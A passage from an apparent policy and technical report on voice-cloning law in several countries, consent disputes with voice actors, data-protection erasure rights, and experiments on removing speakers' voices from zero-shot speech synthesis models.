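Illinois also lets a person sue over how a company gathered its data, even if no one has heard a clone. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, regulates the collection, storage and destruction of fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints. A company must disclose what it collects and get written consent. If it doesn't, the person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving any financial loss. Common Dreams reports thousands of lawsuits under the act and major settlements by companies including Facebook and Clearview AI.

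In May 2026 a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued nine companies under this law: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung. The plaintiffs include broadcast journalists Carol Marin and Philip Rogers, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that Google took in hundreds of thousands of hours of speech and extracted the speakers' voiceprints to build products such as Gemini Live. Loevy & Loevy's *NVIDIA BIPA Complaint* (2026) makes similar allegations about several models, including Magpie TTS Zeroshot. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) noted that the recordings were publicly available. However, BIPA's consent rule has no general exception for material found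 online.

None of the nine companies responded when Capitol News Illinois asked for comment. In late July, Google and Meta asked the courts to dismiss the suits against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

Whether training a speech model creates a voiceprint depends partly on the model's design. The speaker encoder in Jia and colleagues' system produces output that closely resembles a voiceprint. F5-TTS has no such encoder, so the developer of a model like it could argue that it never measured anyone's identity. Plaintiffs could respond that the model can continue speech in a person's voice only by capturing what makes that voice recognisable.

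In June 2026, a federal judge in California refused to end a suit accusing Meta of collecting voiceprints from users of its Messenger app, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026). Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reported that the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained the plaintiff's recordings in a form that could identify her. The case suggests that judges may want evidence on this point.

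BIPA could also matter to people outside the training data. A zero-shot service with a speaker encoder computes an embedding of whoever is in the reference audio. If a court treats that embedding as a voiceprint, the service may be collecting biometric data about a stranger every time a customer uploads someone else's voice. A company that stores embeddings of people who have opted out, so that it can block their voices, would face the same legal uncertainty, but it could ask those people for written consent when they apply to opt out.

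Musicians have brought related suits against makers of AI music. In one, the singer Jason Isbell and others accuse Suno of extracting and exploiting the attributes that identify them, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

### Outside the United States

China's Civil Code extends its protections for a person's portrait to their voice. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied this rule in the case of a voice artist surnamed Yin, who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. That company owned the copyright in the recordings and passed some of them to a software company, which used them to build and sell a text-to-speech voice. Yin heard this synthetic voice in videos made with an app.

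The court held that her rights covered a synthetic voice that listeners could recognise as hers, and that owning the recordings did not include permission to clone her voice. It ordered the media company and the software company that made the tool to pay her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). Both companies had known where the voice came from. The app's operator, which had bought the voice through ordinary channels, had to apologise but did not have to pay compensation.

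Indian courts have acted faster, although mostly through interim orders, which a court grants on a preliminary view of the case before any trial. India has no statute devoted to personality rights, so judges draw on privacy, performers' rights and the law against passing off (misleading the public about who is behind a product). In September 2023 the Delhi High Court protected the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court barred several defendants from exploiting the singer Arijit Singh's voice, and held that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's rights. It granted the singer Asha Bhosle similar protection in 2025. All three orders are interim and protect celebrities, and it is uncertain how much protection an unknown person could expect.

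Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to use copyright law to protect people's voices and appearance. Its draft would let anyone, famous or not, object to the sharing of realistic digital imitations of them, except in satire and parody. Protection would last for 50 years after death, and the law would take effect on 31 March 2026. The draft covers publishing imitations, so a developer could comply even if its model could still make them.

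Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires labels on synthetic audio but not the consent of the person whose voice is copied, so an unauthorised clone with a correct label complies with it. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and those who use such systems professionally must disclose deepfakes. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for both duties, although the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to give systems already on the market longer to add the marks. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money does not go to the person whose voice was copied.

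### What an actor agrees to

Nearly all these rules depend on consent, and Lehrman's experience shows how specific consent can be. In May 2020 a user of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, asked him to record some scripts "for research purposes". Before delivering the files, he asked for and received assurances that the buyer would use them for nothing else and that nobody would rearrange them. The buyer paid him $1,200. In July 2023 he and Sage heard what they took to be his voice on a podcast he had not recorded.

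Sage had asked similar questions in 2019. Her buyer, who she says was one of Lovo's founders, told her that the recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. She received $400. A few months later Lovo played part of her recording beside a clone of her voice in a presentation to investors.

Lovo's defence relied on Fiverr's terms of service, which generally transfer all intellectual property in finished work to the buyer. But the terms for voice-overs are narrower. The basic price excludes use in commercials, and Lovo had not bought the more expensive packages. Oetken found it plausible that the actors' messages had restricted Lovo further. He noted that neither academic research nor testing scripts for radio would include building a commercial model.

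An actor can give four separate permissions: to record her, to publish the recording, to train a model on it, and to let customers make the model speak in her voice. The Beijing court distinguished permission to publish from permission to synthesize when it held that a copyright owner could not license Yin's voice. An actor might also accept training that improves a model's pronunciation, provided that nobody can select her voice. With a zero-shot model, a developer cannot keep that promise simply by leaving her off the list of available voices, because a user can supply a recording of her.

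Broad consent can defeat a person's claim over their voice. Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, reports that a judge dismissed a voiceprint suit under California law in September 2026 after finding that the plaintiff had authorised Meta's use of his voice data. Few people remember what they accepted when they opened an account. Yelovets, in *When a voice becomes data*, concludes that companies need records of how they collected, transformed, shared and eventually deleted each piece of voice data. Without them, a developer that receives a complaint may be unable to tell which permissions it has.

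Withdrawing consent is harder to enforce than limiting it at the start. After the actors' lawyer wrote to Lovo in August 2023, the company replied that it had full permission but had removed the two voices anyway. The actors allege that both remained available. They also allege that Lovo used Lehrman's recordings to train its system more broadly. Removing "Kyle Snow" from the list of voices would not undo such training. Whether a person can demand that their voice be deleted from the model itself depends mostly on data-protection law and regulators' orders.

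### Parody, sound-alikes and signing away a voice

Critics worry first about restricting speech that needs no permission, such as a satirist's imitation of a president or a documentary's reconstruction of a speech that nobody recorded. In *Midler*, Noonan accepted that "informative or cultural" uses of someone's identity are immune, and New York's law does not cover matters of public interest. The Tennessee and California statutes also have exceptions for news, commentary and parody. Even so, three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns about the NO FAKES Act when they voted for it in committee, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The National Association of Broadcasters, many of whose members produce news, supports the bill.

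Legal exceptions protect a satirist who can afford to go to court, but platforms usually decide whether to remove a clip much earlier, when a complaint arrives. They risk liability if they leave the clip up but little if they take it down. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, oppose the bill, and Ground News reports that critics warn of a "heckler's veto", in which anyone can get lawful material removed by complaining. Supporters can reply that a fake endorsement spreads within hours, so the right would be worthless if people had to wait for a judge. I have found no version of the rule that prevents both the removal of lawful clips and harmful delays in removing fakes.

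Removing a voice from a model sharpens this conflict because it doesn't distinguish between uses. A court can judge an existing imitation by its purpose, but removing a politician's voice stops satirists as well as fraudsters from generating it with that model. A satirist could still hire an impressionist, so the loss is tolerable for a sketch show but more serious for someone working alone with no budget.

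Oetken rejected Lehrman and Sage's trademark theory partly because it would have let them sue people who naturally sound like them. He imagined a new actor whose voice happened to resemble one of theirs. Because trademark law does not require intent, they could have sued that actor for doing the same job. The rule in *Midler* avoids this problem by requiring deliberate imitation, and New York's Civil Rights Law avoids it by requiring use of the plaintiff's own voice.

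Deliberate imitation can be hard to prove. In May 2024 OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to voice the product, complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI replied that it had hired another actress, who used her natural voice. If so, a right that let Johansson block the voice would have deprived the other actress of work.

Finally, if the law treats a voice as property, its owner can sell it. Oetken cited a case in which the Cousteau Society stopped Jacques Cousteau's granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business, because he had assigned his rights to the society before he died. A young performer who badly needs work could similarly lose control of her voice by signing a long contract.

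The NO FAKES Act would limit licences for digital replicas to ten years, and the California and New York contract laws invalidate some vague clauses. Neither approach does much to correct unequal bargaining power. A studio can still list many specific uses, and under the California rule even a vague clause can be valid if the performer had a lawyer when she signed.

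## Can a person demand that a trained model be changed?

Likeness laws mostly govern how people use a copied voice, so a company can comply with them and still keep a model that could make the same copy again. European data-protection law comes closest to letting a person demand a change to the model itself, because it gives individuals a right to have their data erased. In the United States, the FTC has made a company destroy whole models. Both remedies depend on what a company did with somebody's data, so they offer much less to people whose recordings the company never had.

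### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people require an organisation to erase personal data about them. They need a ground, such as unlawful processing or withdrawal of the consent the organisation relied on. Exceptions cover some research uses and data that the organisation must keep by law. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a recording of a recognisable voice normally qualifies, even without a name attached.

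Biometric data is a narrower category with stricter rules. The GDPR defines it as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural traits and allows or confirms their unique identification. An ordinary voicemail doesn't meet this definition merely because somebody could analyse it. A speaker embedding probably does if a company uses it to check who is talking. It is less clear whether the strictest rules cover an embedding that only controls how a synthesizer sounds, because those rules apply to biometric data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. The right to erasure covers both ordinary and biometric personal data, so the distinction mainly affects whether the company needed explicit consent.

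Applying Article 17 to recordings in a company's storage is fairly simple. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that it is "still very much up for debate" whether the article also applies to a model trained on them, although many machine-learning researchers assume that it does. A model usually learns from thousands of people or more, and Bogen and colleagues think that scrapping the whole model at one person's request would be an extreme reading of the law.

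### When a model contains personal data

In September 2024 Ireland's data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, leaves regulators to decide case by case, except that a model designed to provide information about the people in its training data can never count as anonymous. One of the EDPB's two examples of such a model is a generative model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic that person.

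A company that builds a dedicated model of an actor's voice therefore can't dismiss her request by arguing that the weights are only numbers. She would still need one of the grounds in Article 17, and a valid contract could leave her without one.

For other models, the EDPB said a regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if the developer shows that personal data about the people in the training set cannot be extracted by means reasonably likely to be used, and that the model's outputs do not relate to those people. The chance of either kind of leak must be insignificant.

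This test is hard to apply to zero-shot speech models. Suppose an actor's recordings were in the training data of a model like F5-TTS. If a user gives the model a clip from her demo reel, it speaks in her voice, and the output plainly relates to her. But the developer could reply that the identifying information came from the clip, and that the model would do the same for someone who wasn't in the training data. The VoiceBox experiment supports this reply, because the model copied ten people almost as well after it was retrained without them.

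The actor could point out that Lertpetchpun and colleagues found speakers in the training data harder to suppress, which suggests that the weights hold some trace of them. But this does not show that anyone could extract her voice from the model without a clip. She might have a stronger case if she showed that an outsider could tell from the model that her recordings were in the training set. The EDPB also mentions this kind of inference.

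If a developer used personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer or restrict what it does with the data. They can also order it to delete particular people's data, which those people can request themselves, according to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024). Where proportionate, regulators can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, though they may consider whether retraining would be enough. But if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. Regulators could then still fine the developer for the training, but the developer could keep the model.

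### Model deletion in the United States

The FTC has forced a Californian company, Everalbum, to delete models without having to settle whether the models contained anyone's data. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever, and in 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC, the company told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition, which it sold to other businesses. It kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

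The FTC (2021) finalized the settlement that May. It required Everalbum to delete those photos, any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos, and the face embeddings of everyone who had not expressly consented to them. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company has to give up what it gained from the data. It is much cruder than unlearning, because the company loses the entire model, including whatever the model learned from people who had no objection.

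The FTC used a milder remedy in a 2023 case about voice recordings. It accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, not fully honouring parents' deletion requests, and using unlawfully kept data to improve the Alexa algorithm. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, and a federal court entered the order, according to Fox Business' *Amazon agrees to $25M settlement over Alexa unlawfully storing children's voice recordings*. Amazon had to delete certain recordings, and it may not use voice data that customers have asked it to delete to create or improve any data product. The FTC's announcement mentions no deletion of existing models. An order like this keeps a child's voice out of the next version of Alexa but does not remove what the current version has learned. The case also concerned speech recognition, so the order did not have to address a model that could imitate the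 children's voices.

Neither case gives individuals a right to demand that a model be changed. The FTC decides which companies to pursue, and it acted in these cases because the companies had broken promises to customers or the rules on children's data. It would find it harder to act against a speech company that trained on public podcasts and made no promises.

### Gayanne Potter and ScotRail

A dispute in Scotland shows how little a person may achieve even when a company sells the voice as a named product and admits to having her recordings. In 2021 Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist, recorded scripts for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish text-to-speech company. She says she was told the work was for accessibility and e-learning software. About two years later a friend sent her a link to ReadSpeaker's website, where she found a synthetic Scottish voice called Iona. "I'm absolutely certain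 it's my voice", she said in BBC News' *'Stop using my voice'*.

Potter and ReadSpeaker disagree about what she sold. Potter accepts that she signed over her rights to the recordings on standard terms, according to LBC's *Leading voiceover artist violated by ScotRail AI announcements using her voice*, but argues that she could not have consented to a use of AI that did not yet exist in its current form. ReadSpeaker says it has a "very clear contract" allowing it to use synthesised voices for businesses and organisations. Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* reports that Sky News had seen correspondence in which the company appeared to assure her agents that it would never sell the recordings to anybody else. ReadSpeaker's claim and that assurance could both be true, since the company could sell a voice built from the recordings without selling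 the recordings.

Potter asked ReadSpeaker to stop using her data and offered to repay her fee, which she called minimal, if it deleted the data. By her account in STV News' *Actress says ScotRail’s new AI announcer uses her voice data without permission*, the company refused and its lawyers "simply shut down conversations". ReadSpeaker says it has "comprehensively addressed" her concerns with her lawyer several times.

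In May 2025 Potter read a news story about passengers who disliked the new robotic announcer on ScotRail's trains, and discovered that the announcer was Iona. She asked ScotRail to remove it and offered to record the announcements herself. ScotRail replied that it had no plans to remove Iona and that the dispute was between Potter and ReadSpeaker. She believed that data-protection law required her consent, but the UK's Information Commissioner's Office told her that the case was outside its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker controlled the data. She would presumably have had to complain to the Swedish regulator.

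Political pressure changed ScotRail's mind. The Scottish government owns the company, and an opposition politician raised the matter with the First Minister, John Swinney. On 5 June Swinney said that ScotRail was "fixing" the system, according to *Scotrail ‘fixing’ controversial use of AI voiceover, Swinney says* (Villegas, 2025). In August the government's transport agency announced that ScotRail would replace the voice "as soon as practicable", according to BBC News' *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*.

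The replacement arrived in December. It was another synthetic voice, also built with ReadSpeaker, and was based on Vannessa Sloan, who works in ScotRail's customer information team. ScotRail chose her from eight colleagues who had recorded samples, and she spent 18 studio sessions recording words, sounds and station names. *ScotRail launches new AI announcer* (Claridge, 2025) reported that the voice would begin on one class of train and spread to others in 2026. Iona was still for sale on ReadSpeaker's website (Russell, *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row*).

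Potter got at least a promise that her voice would be taken off the trains, but she did not get it removed from ReadSpeaker's catalogue. Her difficulty was that ReadSpeaker had a contract and the regulator she approached would not take the case. The obstacle does not seem to have been technical, since Iona was a single named product that ReadSpeaker could have withdrawn. Iona also looks very much like the EDPB's example of a model that cannot be anonymous.

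### Deleting data and suppressing outputs

Potter wanted ReadSpeaker to delete her data, and she wanted to stop hearing a machine that sounded like her. If a voice is built from one person's recordings, deleting everything would achieve both. Bogen and colleagues argue that with a general model, these are separate goals that need separate methods. They use "suppression" to mean both redaction and inference-time blocking. People call both deletion and suppression "unlearning", and then expect either one to achieve what the other does.

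Suppression leaves what the model learned from a person's data in its weights, so it would not satisfy a law that requires a company to remove that data from training. Deletion doesn't reliably prevent similar outputs, because models generalise. For example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Its training data included personal photographs of the character but no unlicensed Disney images.

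Another of their examples is closer to voice cloning. A developer retrains a model without a certain man's data. A user then types in some public facts about him, and the model combines these with what it learned from similar people to reveal something about his health. The user supplies information the retrained model lacks, just as someone cloning a voice supplies the reference audio.

Deletion also requires finding the data. For photographs, Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request should cover family pictures or shots with the person in the background. The same question applies to recordings of interviews and overheard conversations. F5-TTS trains without speaker labels, so its developer might have to run a speaker verifier over the entire dataset to find one person's clips. Protecting that person's privacy would then involve computing voiceprints of everyone in the dataset.

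The method a company needs depends on its legal duty. If the complaint is that it trained on someone's data without consent, deletion may be enough, even if the model can still produce something similar. Other duties concern what the public can see or hear. In 2019, for example, the EU's highest court held that Google should suppress certain search results about a person, hiding them from users in Europe without necessarily deleting the underlying information. A developer that retrained its model without an actor's recordings might satisfy Article 17 but still be liable under a likeness statute if its service later sold speech in her voice.

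Speech researchers often treat suppressing a voice and erasing a person's data as the same goal. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) present their method as a way to implement the right to be forgotten. But the method is voice redaction, a kind of suppression, and a regulator could reasonably ask what had happened to the data. Suppression may also require a company to keep samples of the voice it is trying to block.

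Bogen and colleagues doubt that the technology will ever deliver full compliance or improve much soon. They suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, for instance by testing how hard it is to extract the suppressed material. I think they are slightly too pessimistic about voices. They argue partly that no program can measure whether a picture is too similar to Spiderman under copyright law. A speaker verifier can at least score how similar two voices are, and a regulator could set a limit on that score, though listeners would sometimes disagree with it.

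### A person with no data to erase

These protections do little for a private person whose only public recording is an eight-second voicemail. The EDPB's two conditions protect people whose data the developer used to train the model. A model could meet both, count as anonymous, and still clone her voice. An order like the one against Everalbum would be no more help to her, since the developer never took her data.

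If someone uploads a voicemail message that a woman recorded to a voice-cloning service, she has rights over that data. The clip and the speech generated from it are both personal data about her, and the GDPR applies to data that a company handles while running a model, even if the model itself is anonymous. She could ask the service to erase the clip and the output, and object to further use of them. But she would have to know about the upload, and a fraudster is unlikely to tell her. If the fraudster runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the model's developer never receives the clip and has nothing to erase.

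A person who is absent from the training data needs suppression, but it is hard to find a duty in Article 17 to provide it. The Google ruling helps her only by analogy, because Google's index contained entries about the person who complained, whereas the speech model has no entry for her.

If a developer agreed to redact her voice anyway, the redaction would add information about her to the weights, and that information would arguably be personal data. She could then ask the developer to erase it, but erasing it would undo the protection.

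## Does deleting a person's recordings and retraining remove the voice?

Kim and colleagues used exact unlearning, retraining VoiceBox without the recordings of ten speakers, but the model could still copy those speakers' voices. The evidence is a set of similarity scores, which are easy to misread without knowing how real voices score on the same scale.

### When a voice counts as gone

Kim and colleagues first measured how similar real recordings are. From LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, they drew 100 random pairs of clips by the same person and 100 pairs by different people. Speaker similarity averaged 0.66 for the same-person pairs, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76, and 0.09 for the different-person pairs, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17. After a successful removal, the model's output should be about as similar to the removed speaker as a stranger's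 voice is.

A follow-up paper, *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, used this comparison to set thresholds. Kim and colleagues scored 200 LibriSpeech pairs with the same verifier. Excluding outliers, pairs of different people scored at most 0.32, and pairs from the same person scored at least 0.46. The researchers therefore count a voice as removed if its average similarity is below 0.32, and as retained if the average is at least 0.46.

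Both marks are lenient. An output can pass the removal test while sounding as close to the removed speaker as an unusually similar stranger would. The marks also apply to averages, so a model could pass and still copy the person well in some clips. For retained voices, the unmodified VoiceBox scores 0.649, so a modified version could lose over a quarter of that similarity and still pass.

### Why scores from different verifiers don't compare

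These marks apply only to the verifier that produced them. In their StyleTTS2 study, Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a hypothetical perfect filter that detected all reference audio from removed speakers and replaced it with a clip of someone else. The resulting speech was in another person's voice, yet its average similarity to the removed speaker was about 0.63, compared with 0.88 without the filter. On the scale Kim and colleagues used, 0.63 would indicate a well-preserved voice. The scales differ this much even though both verifiers use the same speech model, WavLM.

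Default thresholds vary even more widely. The verifier in the StyleTTS2 study classifies two clips as the same person if they score above 0.86. *speechbrain.inference.speaker module*, the documentation by Rouhe, Plantinga and colleagues for an open-source speech toolkit, gives a default of 0.25. Two clips that score 0.5 would therefore count as the same person under the toolkit's default but not under the study's.

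Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, advise researchers to compare similarity scores with those of genuine recordings of the same speaker, as Kim and colleagues did. They also found that clip length and noise affect the scores. They divided one speaker's clips into two groups and measured how often a verifier failed to tell the groups apart. With a random division, the error rate was about 50 percent, as expected when both groups contain the same voice. When they separated short clips from long ones, the rate fell to between 30 and 39 percent, depending on the verifier. Moderate white noise reduced it to between 15 and 38 percent. A removal method could therefore lower its similarity score slightly just by making the audio noisier.

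The same experiments showed that speaker embeddings mostly capture pitch and timbre and largely miss rhythm. A changed model could therefore get a low score and still keep the speaker's timing.

Choosing a more accurate verifier doesn't necessarily help. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, trained verifiers in 35 configurations and compared their scores with listeners' ratings of how alike two different people sounded. A verifier's error rate at telling people apart barely correlated with its agreement with listeners (+0.07). The training objective mattered much more. Changing it for one network raised agreement with listeners from 0.111 to 0.406 at the same error rate. This is a problem for any pass mark, because the output after a removal should already be a different voice, and the test has to measure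 how close that voice sounds to the original.

### Two other measures: AUC and spk-ZRF

Lertpetchpun and colleagues partly avoid the problem of scale with a measure called AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one random output for a retained speaker and one for a removed speaker, and score each against its own reference audio. Call the scores s_r and s_f. Ignoring ties, AUC is the probability that the retained speaker's score is higher:

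AUC = P(s_r > s_f)

An AUC of 0.5 means that the model copies removed speakers about as well as retained ones, and 1 means that every removed speaker's score is below every retained speaker's. With one removed speaker, the untouched StyleTTS2 scored 0.47 and the perfect filter 0.90. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching a verifier's scale doesn't change it, but a verifier that ranks voices differently would give a different AUC.

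The perfect filter's AUC is a realistic target. It is below 1 because some copies of retained speakers are poor and some substitute voices resemble the removed person. A score well above it is suspect, because the method's output may be less like the removed speaker than a normal human voice would be. AUC also doesn't measure resemblance to other people on the removal list, which the same researchers measure separately with a score called FSSIM.

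Neither similarity nor AUC reveals whether the model always substitutes the same voice, which might help someone work back to the original. Kim and colleagues designed spk-ZRF, short for "speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting", to measure this. For each test sentence, they generate speech twice. The changed model receives the text and the reference audio, while the original model receives only the text and so speaks in a random voice. A verifier produces an embedding of each result, and a function called softmax turns the two embeddings into lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. Call these lists P and Q, and their average M. The difference between them is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

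JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ M) = Σ_k P(k) log(P(k) / M(k))

The final score averages the divergence over all n sentences and subtracts it from 1:

spk-ZRF = 1 − (1/n) Σ_i JSD_i

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the voices are as random as those the original model produces without reference audio.

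The spk-ZRF scores fall in a narrow range. For the removed speakers, the untouched VoiceBox scored 0.846 and the best method, teacher-guided unlearning, scored 0.871, a gain of 0.025, while similarity fell from 0.708 to 0.169. For retained speakers, exact unlearning lowered spk-ZRF by 0.034, from 0.857 to 0.823, although their similarity hardly changed. The differences between methods are statistically significant, but a gain of 0.025 is hard to interpret when an unrelated change can shift the score by more.

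The formula is part of the problem because it compares each output with one random voice. Two voices picked at random usually differ, so even perfectly random substitutes would score below 1. The scale also varies between studies. Lee and colleagues, using another verifier, measured 0.925 for an unmodified F5-TTS model, higher than the best removal score on VoiceBox. Similarity and word error rate are more informative about whether deletion works.

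### VoiceBox without ten of its speakers

Kim and colleagues trained their own VoiceBox model on LibriHeavy, which contains about 50,000 hours of read English from about 7,000 people. They picked ten speakers at random, excluding people with unusually little or unusually much audio, and trained a second model in the same way without those ten speakers' recordings. They tested both models with three-second clips from the ten speakers as reference audio.

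They also tried three ways of changing the original model that take less computation than retraining. They checked the effect on retained speakers using LibriSpeech recordings of people who were in neither training set.

| Model | Similarity, removed speakers | Word error rate, removed speakers | Similarity, retained speakers | Word error rate, retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VoiceBox | 0.708 | 2.1% | 0.649 | 2.1% |
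| Retrained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 2.2% | 0.643 | 2.3% |
| Trained further on everyone else | 0.675 | 2.3% | 0.658 | 2.2% |
| Gradient reversed for the ten | 0.402 | 5.0% | 0.437 | 6.1% |
| Divergence maximised for the ten | 0.179 | 47.2% | 0.408 | 5.2% |

Deleting the recordings and retraining lowered the similarity by only 0.021, about 3 percent, to 0.687. This is far above the 0.32 pass mark and slightly above the 0.66 average for two real recordings of the same person.

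A copy can score higher than a real recording, probably because it also reproduces the sound of the room and microphone in the reference audio. A listening test fits this explanation. Its 25 participants, who were instructed to consider background noise and acoustic conditions as well as the voice, rated the original model's copies of the removed speakers 4.44 out of 5 for similarity and real recordings of those speakers 3.89. The test did not include the retrained model, so the evidence that exact unlearning fails comes only from automatic scores. But the verifier's flaws are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.687 and a stranger's typical 0.09.

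The cause of the small drop is less clear. The missing recordings may have made the copies slightly worse, or the two training runs may have differed slightly by chance. Kim and colleagues report only one retrained model, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

The researchers also tested the original model on a person from another collection, LibriTTS, whose recordings were never in the training data. It copied this person's voice with a similarity of 0.678, close to the 0.687 for the ten deleted speakers. Deletion apparently worked as intended, making the ten equivalent to speakers outside the training data, but VoiceBox copies such speakers very well.

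The ten people in the experiment contributed a tiny share of the data, about twenty minutes of audio each, or roughly three of the 50,000 hours in total. Deletion might have a larger effect in a model where one actor supplied a large share of the training data, or where nobody else had a similar accent.

### Why the voice survives

*Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models* (Kong and Chaudhuri, 2023) distinguishes models that take a label from models that take a continuous input. A model with a fixed list of labels has to learn one distribution of outputs for each label. A model that takes a continuous input, such as a sound recording, has endless possible inputs, and it has to generalise to the many that never appear in training.

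Generalising is possible because similar inputs usually call for similar outputs. Write p(·|c) for the distribution of speech that should follow from reference audio c. The usual assumption is that there is some constant L such that, for any two inputs c and c′,

distance(p(·|c), p(·|c′)) ≤ L × distance(c, c′)

A model retrained without any recordings of a woman can still copy her voice from a reference clip. The training data still contains thousands of other people, some with her pitch and others with her accent or breathiness. From them the model learns how its output should change as the reference audio changes, and clips that sound alike should produce speech that sounds alike. To stop the model from copying her, the developer would have to delete everyone who sounds somewhat like her, and the model would then copy all of those people badly too.

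Approximate unlearning has the same problem as exact unlearning. Much research on machine unlearning looks for ways to approximate a retrained model with less compute. For a zero-shot speech model, even a perfect approximation would not remove the voice, because the retrained model can still copy it.

Deleting a person's recordings and retraining can work when users select voices by label, as in Arık and colleagues' Deep Voice 2. If the developer retrained that model without one speaker's recordings but left her row in the table of speaker embeddings, no training example would adjust that row. It would keep its random starting values, between −0.1 and 0.1, so choosing her label would not produce her voice.

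Some label-based models don't even need retraining. Kong and Chaudhuri describe a simple design in which label i selects column i of a matrix M, and that column tells the rest of the network what to generate. To redact label j, the developer copies another column, k, over it. If e_i stands for the list with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, the new matrix M′ satisfies

M′e_i = M e_i for every i other than j

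M′e_j = M e_k

Choosing label j now produces the voice of label k, and every other label works as before. This edit has no direct equivalent in a zero-shot model.

### Further training on everyone else

Full retraining takes a lot of computation, and neural networks often lose abilities that further training does not use. A developer might therefore continue training the original model without the removed speakers. Kim and colleagues did this for 145,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original training. Similarity for the removed speakers fell only to 0.675.

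The extra training never included the ten removed voices, but it kept reinforcing the model's general ability to continue in the voice of the surrounding audio. Similarity for retained speakers rose slightly, from 0.649 to 0.658.

Lee and colleagues found the same with F5-TTS. They trained it further for 52 hours on two graphics processors, using data that excluded ten speakers, and similarity for those ten went from 0.657 to 0.656. Similarity for the retained speakers fell more, from 0.678 to 0.654. Since the result held across two models and two verifiers, the failure is unlikely to be specific to VoiceBox.

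### Reversing the gradient

Another approach is to train the model to do badly on the removed speakers. Ordinary training calculates the gradient of the loss, L, which measures the model's error, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. The negative-gradient method uses only the removed speakers' recordings and moves the weights the other way:

θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. The method failed to remove the ten voices, as similarity for those speakers fell only to 0.402, still above the 0.32 pass mark. It also damaged the retained voices. Their similarity fell to 0.437, just below the 0.46 needed to count as retained, and their word error rate almost tripled.

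The loss here measures errors in the whole spectrogram, which includes the words and sound quality as well as the voice. Increasing it harms all three, and it also affects other speakers because all speakers share the same weights. The loss has no upper limit, so the training has no natural stopping point. Kim and colleagues tried several step sizes and settled on a peak of 10⁻⁸, ten thousand times smaller than in the original training, but the model still deteriorated.

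### Maximising the divergence

The last method adds some protection for retained speakers. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, θ, as a reference while it trains the changed model, θ⁻. For retained speakers the two should produce similar outputs, and for removed speakers their outputs should differ as much as possible. Training minimises

λ KL(θ(x_r, y_r) ‖ θ⁻(x_r, y_r)) − (1 − λ) KL(θ(x_f, y_f) ‖ θ⁻(x_f, y_f))

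where x is reference audio, y is text, r is a retained speaker and f is a removed one. Kim and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight, with λ = 0.5.

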